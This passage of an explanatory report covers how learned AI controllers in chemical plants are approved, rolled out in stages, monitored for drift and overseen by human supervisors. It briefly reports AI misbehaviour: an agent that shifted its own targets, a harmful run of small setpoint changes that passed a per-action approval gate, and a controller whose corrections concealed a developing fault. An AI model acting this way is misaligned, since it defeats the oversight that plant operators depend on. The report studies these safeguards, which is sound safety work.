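The example given for level C is an AI technique that changes how often the plant calls on its safety system, which fits a learned controller that moves a reactor closer to its trip point. A supplier cannot justify claiming level D just because the safety instrumented system has its own hardware, if the AI can still drive the plant into the trip. The level matters because the scheme permits learning during operation only at level D, so a level C controller must finish training before it enters service.

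The second part of the classification has three classes. Engineers can develop and review a class I technology entirely under existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing or a supervising function, to fill the gaps in those standards. For class III, TR 5469 found no known set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. One product can span several classes, since the ordinary code that runs a neural network may belong in class I while the trained network belongs in class II or III.

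TR 5469 describes possible designs that include conventional backups, limits on actions, and redundant AI models, with software to compare or combine their outputs. It allows a monitor to use AI, but engineers must then justify how independent the monitor is of the system it monitors. It warns that tight limits on a controller's output can leave the controller merely imitating the limiter. Something close to this happened to Rosenthal's agent under normal conditions. TR 5469 also suggests making redundancy more effective by using different training data, development teams, hardware and sensing.

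A successor that will set requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being prepared in three parts. The German standards body's entry for Part 1, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, lists a project begun in February 2025 to set requirements, including for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. Part 2 will give guidance on the same uses, according to *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. Part 3 will contain worked examples, and its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, shows a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. That draft still needs revision and approval, and none of the three entries records a published specification. Until the parts are published, plant engineers have to combine the requirements of IEC 61508, which was not written with learned controllers in mind, with the non-binding advice in TR 5469.

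## Deciding whether a learned controller may go into service

Runtime limits reduce the harm a bad controller can do, but a controller that keeps hitting them wastes production and may bring the reactor to its trip point more often. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the controller is good enough before it operates the valves.

Engineers first write down the conditions that the controller must handle and how often each occurs. For the 150 °C reactor, these might be feed between 5 and 25 °C, catalyst up to a fifth more or less active than usual, and a thermometer that lags by up to 30 seconds. They then run the controller in a simulator, search those conditions for failures, and use the results to estimate how often it would fail in service. Finally, they approve the controller, refuse it because it needs retraining, or abstain because they need more evidence. The plant stays under its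 existing control unless they approve the new controller.

Official advice follows the same order. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight other agencies, advises plant owners to try AI on test equipment first, then on more realistic systems, before using it in production. It recommends production use only after "sufficient testing" but does not specify how much is sufficient.

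### What a clean test record can show

Suppose the controller completes n simulated batches without a failure, each under conditions drawn at random. If its true failure rate is p per batch, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Three hundred test runs without a failure are only enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a controller's failure rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

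The same rule works for hours of operation. The Yokkaichi controller's 840 hours without a manual takeover support a rate below about one takeover in 280 hours, or twelve days. To show fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, which is only the threshold for SIL 1 in frequent use, engineers would need 300,000 hours without such a failure, or 34 years. A software architect for driver-assistance systems, interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), aims for 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, which would take 34,000 years to show.

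The difficulty of proving reliability by testing long predates learned controllers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that can be tested much faster than real time. Many chemical processes are slow enough to qualify. If a simulator takes one second to reproduce an eight-hour shift, it can cover 300,000 hours of operation in about ten and a half hours. But failure-free tests would then show only how the controller performs in the simulator, and running more of them would not correct the simulator's errors.

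The rule also assumes independent trials. Hours on a real column are not independent, because 840 consecutive winter hours may contain only a few distinct kinds of feed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call the assumption approximate at best for successive decisions by a self-driving car. They also show that if logs record that a safety monitor failed, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger, even assessors who try to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. In a plant, the two kinds of failure are switching to the fallback controller needlessly and failing to switch when it is needed.

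Testing many candidates weakens the evidence further. Suppose an engineer trains twenty controllers that all fail in 1% of batches and tests each in 300 runs. Each has about a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is nearly two in three. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) corrects for this by making each test stricter as the number of candidates grows. With twenty candidates and an overall error of 5%, each controller would need about 600 failure-free runs instead of 300.

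### Searching near the boundary of failure

Most runs in random testing cover conditions where the result is obvious. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for approving controllers trained by reinforcement learning that concentrates testing on conditions where the result is in doubt. The method starts from a "deployment contract" with four parts: the mix of operating conditions, the largest acceptable failure probability (5% by default), the tolerated chance of a wrong approval (10%) and the fallback controller.

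The details of the contract decide a great deal. In the study, 70% of the scenarios were normal and 30% were stressful. A controller that never fails in normal conditions and fails in one stressful scenario out of seven has an overall failure rate of 4.3%, so it counts as safe. The definition of failure matters as much. Each simulated run receives a score

f = 1 − (0.5v + 0.3c + 0.2r)

where v is the rate of limit violations, c measures the worst outcomes and r is the recovery time as a fraction of the run. A score below 0.8 is a failure. Because the three terms add up, a run with a violation rate of 20% can pass if the other two terms contribute no more than 0.1 between them. This may be tolerable for paper that is slightly too damp. For a reactor, the contract should probably count any crossing of the temperature limit as a failure.

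The search begins with 50 simulations. A statistical model then estimates the score μ(x) under any condition x that the software has not yet simulated, with an uncertainty σ(x), and the next simulation uses the condition with the highest value of

a(x) = −|μ(x) − 0.8| + βσ(x) + γw(x)

The first term favours conditions near the pass mark, the second favours those where the model's predictions are uncertain, and the third, w(x), favours those that are common under the contract. The constants β and γ set the terms' relative weights. If the reactor's controller scores 0.95 with a thermometer lag of 5 seconds and 0.5 with a lag of 30, a run at 15 seconds is more informative than another at 5. Zheng and colleagues also recommend testing near such boundaries, but warn that a threshold calibrated by testing is empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee.

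Because the search is designed to find failures, the share of its runs that fail would overstate the controller's failure rate. Jang and colleagues instead feed summary statistics from the search to a small neural network, the certifier, which outputs a predicted risk, p̂. They measure how large the certifier's error tends to be and add a margin to allow for it, a technique called conformal calibration.

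For this they take 500 other controllers and run each through fresh scenarios drawn from the contract. A controller that fails in more than 5% of them is unsafe. A safe controller gets an error score of zero, and an unsafe one gets 1 − p̂, which is large when the certifier rated it as low-risk. The 451st smallest of the 500 scores becomes the margin, q. If a new controller comes from the same source as the 500, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds q is about 10%. The decision rule has three outcomes:

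- **Approve** if p̂ + q is at most 0.05.
- **Refuse** if p̂ is above 0.05.
- **Abstain** in all other cases, and leave the plant to the fallback controller.

Jang and colleagues tried the method on two simulated plants. One was a company's digital twin of a paper machine, with 18 sensors and 3 actuators, where the controller had to keep the paper's weight per area within 2% of its target and its moisture within 1.5%. The other was the Tennessee Eastman process, a public benchmark of a chemical plant with 52 measured variables and 21 programmed disturbances. The table gives averages over both plants. A false approval is an approved controller that turns out to be unsafe, and the percentages are shares of all approvals.

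| Approval method | False approvals | Controllers decided | False approvals when each method decides 85% | Simulations in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% | 4.8% | 152 |
| Deep ensemble (several networks whose disagreement signals doubt) | 8.6% | 79.8% | 8.2% | 320 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 9.2% | 81.4% | 8.8% | 280 |
| Straddle (boundary search without the contract term) | Not reported | Not reported | 7.2% | 185 |

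DEPLOY-RL made roughly half as many false approvals as the deep ensemble, the best baseline in the main comparison, and also decided more cases. It did slightly better on the paper machine (3.7%) than on the chemical plant (5.1%). Its lead over the straddle method is smaller. The claim that it needs half as many simulations holds against the first two baselines, but it needs only 18% fewer than straddle.

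### What the 10% guarantee covers

The mathematical guarantee limits to 10% the probability that a controller is both approved and unsafe, which is a different quantity from the 4.4%. Suppose the gate assesses 1,000 controllers and approves 200, of which 100 are unsafe. The guarantee holds, because 100 is 10% of 1,000, but half of the approved controllers are unsafe. A plant manager needs to know the share of approved controllers that fail, which the study measured but does not guarantee. The 88.6% counts refusals as well as approvals, and the paper does not report the split between them.

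The guarantee also requires the new controller to be similar to the 500 in the calibration set, which came from 18 training configurations, each repeated with about 28 random starting points. A plant is more likely to submit the best of many candidates, or a supplier's controller built with another algorithm. Jang and colleagues list such selection as a violation of their assumptions. When they applied the method across the two plants, false approvals rose to between 12% and 15%.

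Changed operating conditions have a similar effect. When conditions differed from the contract by 10%, false approvals rose to 7.2%, and at 30% they reached 19.4%. Repeated recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. These results also come from simulation, so they provide little information about errors in the simulator. Jang and colleagues describe the method as one gate in a longer process that should include checks on the digital twin and a trial beside the real controller.

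Another problem with the printed formula is that it gives every safe controller an error score of exactly zero. If 49 or fewer of the 500 are unsafe, at least 451 scores are zero, so q is zero too. The approval and refusal thresholds are then both 5%, and the gate never abstains. The guarantee still holds, but only trivially, because when fewer than a tenth of controllers are unsafe, a gate that approved all of them would also satisfy it.

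If 50 or more calibration controllers are unsafe, the gate can approve a controller only if q is no larger than 0.05. This requires the certifier to have predicted a risk of at least 95% for all but at most 49 of the unsafe ones. In the study, controllers trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and no gate had a false-approval rate of 29.4%. If the same share of calibration controllers were unsafe, 147 would be unsafe, and at least 98 of those would need a predicted risk of 95% or more. That is implausible if p̂ predicts a failure rate, because a controller that fails in 10% of scenarios is unsafe, and a perfectly accurate prediction of 10% would give it an error score of 0.9. It is more plausible if p̂ is the probability that the controller is unsafe. The paper's wording allows either reading.

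The paper reports that 11.4% of controllers were left undecided, which the printed rule cannot produce when q is zero. If q is positive but small enough to allow approvals, the rule abstains only when the predicted risk is between 0.05 − q and 0.05, a band at most five percentage points wide. That band could contain 11.4% of the controllers, but readers cannot check because the paper gives neither q nor the number of unsafe calibration controllers. The code may also have used a different score. The measured error rates apply to the code that was run, but it is unconfirmed whether the 10% guarantee does too.

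Even a sound approval process lets some unsafe systems through, and these can account for most of the risk. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which assessments before operation proved badly wrong. In an example from Strigini (2025), 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but 10% have one in a hundred flights. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in a thousand. A similar calculation applies to DEPLOY-RL, where 95.6% of approved controllers are safe. If those controllers fail in 1% of scenarios and the other 4.4% fail in 30%, the unsafe controllers cause more than half of all failures.

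### Widening authority in stages

One response to this doubt is to limit the harm a wrong approval can do at first. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose restricting a new system's early use so that its risk stays acceptable, and extending that use as evidence of safe operation builds up. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes the same argument for aircraft. Flight tests cannot justify confidence in an aircraft type's whole service life, but they may justify it for six months with a small fleet. Safe operation in those months is then evidence for the next six with a larger fleet. A company with ten similar columns could likewise start by using the controller on one of them.

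Published plans for putting learned controllers into service agree on most stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends tests on unseen scenarios, then stress tests in a simulator, a replay in a digital twin and a "shadow mode", in which the controller records what it would have done while the existing one runs the plant. It then recommends limited control within guardrails, and full control only after engineers have tested the rollback procedure. *LC-Opt* (2025), which concerns data-centre cooling, adds a physical test rig before shadow mode and begins live control on a non-critical part of the equipment.

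Shadow mode is safe because the controller's decisions have no effect on the plant, but its main weakness is that it cannot show what those decisions would have caused. If the AI would have opened the steam valve 5% further, the log does not show the temperature that would have followed. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) compares a controller's advice with real past batches and has the same limitation. The comparison returns to the recorded state of the plant at every step, so errors that would build up over several steps never appear. Rosenthal's agent, which moved its target to follow a drifting purity, could have looked harmless in such a test because the column would not have followed the agent's new targets.

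An advice stage gives better evidence because operators carry out some of the controller's recommendations and the plant responds. As at Yokkaichi, however, operators enter only the recommendations they accept, so the record shows less about what the rejected ones would have done. In the next stage, the controller acts automatically within narrow limits, so operators no longer choose which recommendations are tried, and the possible damage is still small.

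Few plans specify what a controller must achieve before it moves to the next stage. *BALLAST* (2026) does, although it describes a security system that keeps changing a plant's configuration to confuse attackers. It proposes 14 days of shadow mode, ending only when the digital twin's error has stayed below 0.1 for seven consecutive days. The system then operates cautiously for another 14 days, with double the safety margin and half the normal frequency of changes. To pass, it must complete 5,000 changes without a violation. Any violation returns the plant to a fixed configuration and alerts an operator.

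By the 3/n rule, 5,000 changes without a violation are evidence that the violation rate is below 0.06% per change. In full operation the system may make 720 changes a day, so the record is compatible with a violation every two or three days. Full operation also halves the safety margin again, and the trial provides no direct evidence about operation at that margin. The numerical gates are useful because they stop managers from moving on just because a date has arrived. But a plant that cannot tolerate a violation every few days needs a longer trial or a smaller step.

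Trials on real equipment are also hard to compare. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports that a learned controller ran stably in simulation and in a real factory's energy system. But the researchers could not choose the starting conditions for each real run, so those conditions might have caused any difference from the rule-based controller. Plants also have a financial incentive to widen the limits. In Smart Industry's *Autonomy is a journey, not a switch*, Pier Vittorio Rebba of the automation supplier ABB writes that financial pressure pushes plants towards boundaries that a cautious operator "would rightly avoid".

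### Drift, retraining and approval of the new version

A controller is approved for the plant as it was during the tests. Drift detection checks whether the plant and controller still behave as they did then. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists ageing equipment, variable materials, failing sensors and new operating regimes among the causes of drift, which may be sudden, gradual or recurring. For the 150 °C reactor, software could predict the temperature one minute ahead and record the difference from the measured value. If that difference, which normally averages zero, stays near +0.8 °C for several hours, the catalyst may have become more active or the thermometer may be faulty, and operators cannot tell which from the alarm alone.

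Detectors that monitor inputs, such as feed composition, can warn engineers before predictions get worse. With any signal, engineers have to balance fast detection against false alarms. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests retraining when a measure exceeds its threshold for a set number of consecutive periods, or at fixed intervals, such as daily or weekly, where drift is slow. That advice is for software that estimates quantities such as purity. If a controller moves valves, an alarm should first narrow the controller's limits or remove its authority entirely. CISA advises owners to set thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI control.

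*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes three responses to a detected change: retraining the model, alerting a person, or going back to an earlier model. A detector needs some data from the changed process before it can raise an alarm, so data from just before the alarm already partly reflect the change. Engineers therefore have to estimate when the change began and retrain on data from after that point. If the laboratory has analysed only a few samples since then, the new model will be unreliable. Going back to the previous version helps if the latest version caused the problem. If the catalyst has changed, the previous version was not trained for the new conditions either, so the fallback controller is the safer choice.

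A retrained model must then be tested. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), a case study in 3D printing, collects 300 measurements for retraining and another 50 to compare the new model with the old. The new model replaces the old one only if it passes a statistical test. The drift detector then needs 700 more measurements to set a new alarm limit. At one measurement a minute, that would take almost twelve hours, during which the plant would need another safeguard against drift. The 50 measurements may be enough to compare two predictive models, but they show little about rare failures. Even 50 trials of a controller without a failure would support only the claim that its failure rate is below 6%.

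Researchers disagree about how much earlier evidence still applies after a controller is changed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested. Salako and Muhammad cite methods that reuse some earlier evidence by assuming that the change was an improvement. For a retrained controller, that assumption needs testing. According to Zheng and colleagues, engineers need not recheck the whole system if they can show that the new component meets the same requirements at its boundaries with the rest. The controller itself still has to go through approval again.

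With DEPLOY-RL, that means a new search under an updated contract, and perhaps a new calibration set, because a controller retrained on drifted data may no longer resemble the original 500. Computing time need not prevent this, since the study's experiments took about 200 hours on one graphics card. Updating the simulator to match the changed plant is likely to be harder, but without that update the new approval would apply to the plant as it was before the change.

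### Who signs

CISA's guidance states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. It recommends clear roles and the involvement of senior leaders, technical experts and cybersecurity staff. Jang and colleagues leave responsibility for validation in operation with the users of their method. Neither source specifies who must approve a controller in a given plant, and that approval is separate from any legal conformity assessment.

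Responsibility for the decision can be divided by type of evidence. A process engineer confirms that the contract covers the conditions the plant meets, including start-ups and bad feed. A control engineer is responsible for the tests and the simulator, and a safety engineer checks that the controller will not trigger the trip more often than the safety calculations assume. The plant manager then accepts the remaining risk. The approval should specify the software version, the permitted limits and the events that end the approval, such as a drift alarm, a retraining or a change to the equipment.

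A supplier can provide much of this evidence but should not be the only one to sign off on the controller, because it profits from approval and may have built both the controller and the simulator that tested it. CISA advises owners to write into the purchase agreement that the supplier must tell them if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. It also advises that the agreement specify when AI features can be switched off, with the operator in control of the switch.

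## What a human supervisor can and cannot do: noticing, understanding and taking over in time

After approving a controller, a plant still assigns a person to watch it. To prevent an accident, that person has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, decide on a response and act. The plant then takes time to respond. The intervention works only if

t(notice) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(response) < process safety time

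### How a controller can hide a fault

Suppose a reactor loses its heat through a heat exchanger, and a learned controller holds the temperature by adjusting the cooling-water valve. Dirt slowly builds up in the exchanger, which engineers call fouling. If the heat removed is proportional to the valve opening, and the exchanger has lost a fraction f of its cooling ability, the controller needs an opening of

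v = 40% / (1 − f)

A clean exchanger needs the valve 40% open. If fouling removes one percentage point of cooling ability a day, the controller opens the valve to 50% after 20 days, 67% after 40, 80% after 50 and 100% after 60. The temperature has stayed at its setpoint the whole time, so no alarm has sounded.

That afternoon the plant raises the feed by a tenth, which is routine. With a clean exchanger, the valve would open to 44%. Now it cannot open any further, so the temperature starts to rise, and the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter. The process safety time is ten minutes.

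| Stage | What happens | Minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The high-temperature alarm sounds and the supervisor reads it | 2 | 2 |
| Diagnose | The supervisor rules out a faulty thermometer, a more active catalyst and a failed pump, then finds the valve fully open | 6 | 8 |
| Decide and act | The supervisor cuts the feed | 1 | 9 |
| Response | Feed already in the tank keeps reacting before the temperature turns | 3 | 12 |

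The supervisor pays attention throughout but is still two minutes too late, so the safety instrumented system has to stop the reactor. Noticing the rise instantly would save two minutes and leave no margin. Diagnosis takes half the total time, partly because the controller has prevented the most useful clue, a gradual rise in temperature over two months that would have pointed to the exchanger.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it, so that the trend is not apparent until it is out of control. A PID loop would also hide the fouling, but a learned controller that adjusts several valves might hide it better, because it can spread the correction among them so that no single valve looks unusual.

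In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a stricter test than whether somebody was on duty. They distinguish real-time oversight, where a person corrects individual actions, from systemic oversight, where people study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and change the system. An engineer who checked the valve's record every week would have had more than a month to schedule a cleaning, while the supervisor in the control room had ten minutes to act. Gaube and colleagues also warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

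### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, was writing about conventional process control. Her central irony is that designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to do whatever they could not automate. That usually includes handling abnormal situations, the hardest part of the job.

Noticing problems is difficult because very little happens. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a nearly unchanging source for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms are therefore needed, but it is unclear who would notice if the alarms failed. Requiring operators to write down readings does not ensure that they notice a problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

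To diagnose a fault, an operator needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The supervisor of the fouled exchanger has less time than that for the entire intervention.

Manual skill also fades without practice. According to studies that Bainbridge cites, an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. It is then hard to tell whether an odd response from the plant comes from the fault or from the operator's clumsy correction. Bainbridge also suspected that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned by hand, which later operators would not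 have. This may now be true at Yokkaichi, where an operator who joined after 2022 may never have set the column's two valves by hand in routine production.

If a plant installs a computer because it can weigh more factors faster than a person, the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

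### What later experiments found

*Ironies of Automation* is mainly an argument, supported by a few studies. Psychologists later tested part of it, the prediction that more automation improves results while it works but makes them worse when it fails. They called this the "lumberjack effect", from the idea that taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means "degree of automation"), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes the group's own 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on the question.

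The meta-analysis ranked the versions of the system in each experiment from least to most automated, and ranked the results the same way. It then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two rankings match completely, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
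| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing the current state of the plant and what it is likely to do next. All four averages were in the predicted direction, but the one for workload was not statistically significant. They measure how consistently results changed with more automation, not by how much, so a plant manager cannot use them to estimate how many extra minutes a takeover would need. Students took part in most of the experiments, and only three used experts.

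The trade-off looked much stronger in the six experiments comparing automation that analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. Their average was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is a weak basis for a design rule. The trade-off is still plausible, since people who choose the actions themselves have a reason to keep track of the plant.

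In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested how the degree of automation affected licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator. They report that situation awareness rose with more automation, and that they did not observe the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure. Wickens and colleagues replied that the failure was in a plant valve, not in the automation, which guides crews through procedures. They added that each condition had only eight crews, and that the awareness test covered which measurements mattered rather than their values. The crews' own ratings also suggested a loss of involvement. Wickens and colleagues consider it an open question whether the expected effects occur in real workplaces. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, tested experts in a realistic simulation with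 three levels of automation and confirmed some of the laboratory findings.

More automation may well help a trained crew when the plant fails and the support system works, but the laboratory evidence gives reason for concern about failures of the support system itself. The fouled exchanger has features of both cases, because the controller works as designed but still conceals the fault.

### Automation bias

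A supervisor may also accept what a system reports without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the supervisor of the exchanger never looks at the valve because the AI reported nothing unusual. In an error of commission, they follow wrong advice, as when the supervisor replaces a good thermometer because the AI called it faulty. Trust is one cause of such reliance, and reduced attention is another. According to the summary in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), a 2010 review reported that people pay less attention to channels that automation handles.

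Medicine has the best measurements of the second kind of error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support software made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. If that is a relative increase, a clinician who would be wrong in 20 cases out of 100 without the software would be wrong in about 25 if the software gave bad advice. Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes this worse.

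Experts doing their own work may be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Control-room operators are experts with a stake in the outcome, so the laboratory figures may overstate their bias. But many of them work with systems that are almost always right, which gives them little practice in catching errors.

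### 25 seconds for each approval

Requiring a person to approve every action does not work if there are too many actions to check. Suppose one supervisor oversees twelve units, and an AI agent on each proposes a new setpoint every five minutes, the interval in Rosenthal's distillation study. The supervisor would receive 144 proposals an hour and have 25 seconds for each, even with no other duties. If a proper check takes two minutes, checking them all would require almost five people.

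The supervisor would see 1,152 proposals over an eight-hour shift. If one in 500 were harmful, the supervisor would have to spot and reject about two among 1,150 that deserved approval. Checking proposals one at a time can also miss a harmful sequence of small steps, as Rosenthal's simulated gate did. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

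Alarms cause a similar overload, but in bursts. One fault can cause an alarm flood, in which alarms go off throughout the connected equipment. When the exchanger can no longer cool the reactor, alarms for pressure, level, flow and downstream product purity may follow the temperature alarm. If thirty alarms arrive in two minutes, the supervisor has four seconds for each while also trying to diagnose the fault.

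*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes such overload in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 different alarms. The 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering students. One group, whose alarms were not ranked by importance, found the critical alarm by trial and error and reacted more slowly than the other groups. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but none did. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

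Ranking the alarms and changing a button's colour do not require AI. Adding AI advice also led to new errors. Several participants did not notice a suggestion immediately, and some skipped crucial steps while following one. Others tried to follow both the AI and the written procedure, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI.

### The formaldehyde experiment

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used the same simulator to measure how AI advice affects operators. They appear to have compared two of the four groups in the wider study. The paper reports 47 participants, but its groups, 23 without AI and 25 with it, add up to 48. All were chemical engineering graduate students with some knowledge of process control.

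Both groups had an alarm list and procedures on screen. The AI group also had a panel that showed the likely cause of a problem, sometimes before the alarm, and a shortened procedure. A probabilistic model built from expert knowledge identified the fault and calculated a safe range for the control setting. A controller trained by reinforcement learning then proposed an exact value. The panel displayed that value if it fell within the safe range, and otherwise displayed only the range. Participants made every adjustment themselves, so the system kept a human in the loop.

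Each participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes:

- The pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand.
- The nitrogen supply itself failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow backup while limiting the drop in pressure.
- A temperature control failed in the heat-recovery section, and adjusting the cooling water did not help. The participant had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating during an alarm flood, while a field operator dealt with the fault.

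The team recorded reaction and recovery times, the accuracy of control actions, the number of alarms and the final state of the plant. Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, and answered questions about the situation during and after each scenario. They also wore eye-tracking glasses and a watch that measured pulse, skin temperature and the skin's electrical conductance.

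The AI group reacted and recovered faster, followed the expert response more accurately, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. The consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. Abbas and colleagues present the group differences as averages scaled from 0 to 1, so the improvement in minutes or workload points is unclear.

The advantage shrank during the alarm flood, when participants needed it most. The AI group's accuracy fell and its workload rose. The suggested setting kept changing, and participants struggled to follow it precisely while handling the other alarms. Abbas and colleagues propose either letting the AI act by itself in such cases or having operators handle them manually. The first option would remove the delay, but also the human check in the situation where a mistake could have the worst consequences.

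The paper's abstract and conclusion state that the AI increased situation awareness, but its results and discussion report lower awareness in the AI group. The results are more reliable, although both awareness measures are flawed. The questionnaire formula, as printed, subtracts the attention participants had available from the attention the task demanded, so a lower score could mean an easier task. The questions asked during the scenarios avoid that problem, but their timing differed between groups. In the wider study, Amazu and colleagues asked the AI group the first question as early as the second minute, and many others at around the sixth. The AI group therefore had less time to understand what was happening in the plant before answering.

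The experiment also leaves open whether participants relied too much on the AI. Eye-tracking showed that the AI group looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures, and the participants with the least industrial experience tended to ignore the procedures. But the AI's suggestions counted as the best available action in the experiment, so following them was usually sensible. To measure over-reliance, researchers would have to give some participants wrong advice and count how many caught it.

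Abbas and colleagues also trained a model to predict from plant and interface logs which participants would fail during the alarm flood, and they report an accuracy of 95.8%. With such predictions, the system could offer help before the operator runs out of time, but the logs would also become a record of the operator's performance. The participants were students working in one simulated plant, and the researchers call for a larger study with working operators.

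### Fewer approvals and a visible margin

Sorting actions by risk would reduce the number of approvals needed. A plant could let the AI make small changes within a tested range, require approval for larger ones and block the rest. If 5% of the 144 hourly proposals needed approval, the supervisor would get about seven an hour and could spend two minutes on each. The rules should also limit the total change over several hours, or the AI could reach a dangerous setting through small steps that need no approval.

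Sorting by risk removes operators from 95% of the choices, but the 2014 meta-analysis recommended keeping them involved in choosing actions wherever they may have to take over. None of the experiments described here tested sorting by risk in a plant. There is still a strong argument for it, since nobody can make 144 careful decisions an hour, but operators would then need another way to practise.

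A display of the AI's remaining margin would help the supervisor notice and diagnose problems. If the supervisor of the exchanger could see at once that the cooling had reached its limit, diagnosis might take two minutes instead of six. The whole intervention would then take eight minutes and succeed.

The display has to show an estimate of the exchanger's remaining cooling ability, which falls steadily and would therefore give the correct date, rather than only the valve position. On day 40 the valve is 67% open and has been opening by about one percentage point a day, so a simple projection suggests it will last another 35 days. It will actually last 20, because the valve has to open faster as the exchanger gets dirtier.

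Evidence that better displays help is limited. The 2014 meta-analysis found no effect of display design, but it had too few studies to rule one out. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support for industrial tasks, cites research linking more elaborate explanations to stronger over-reliance. But *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A valve position meets this condition because the operator can compare it with last month's.

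For *When Interfaces Adapt*, Öberg (2026) interviewed eight oil and gas operators about screens that AI rearranges to suit the situation. The resulting design principles favour limited and predictable changes, because too much information overloads operators and too little can hide the wider state of the process. Six designers reviewed the principles in a workshop, but nobody has yet tested them in a working control room.

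Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's suggestion until the operator asks for it. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* supports this, finding that people rely less on an AI if they decide before seeing its advice. This protection takes little of the available time when a fault develops over hours, but when the process safety time is ten minutes, it could use up the time that the advice was meant to save.

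### Early handover in Norwegian drilling

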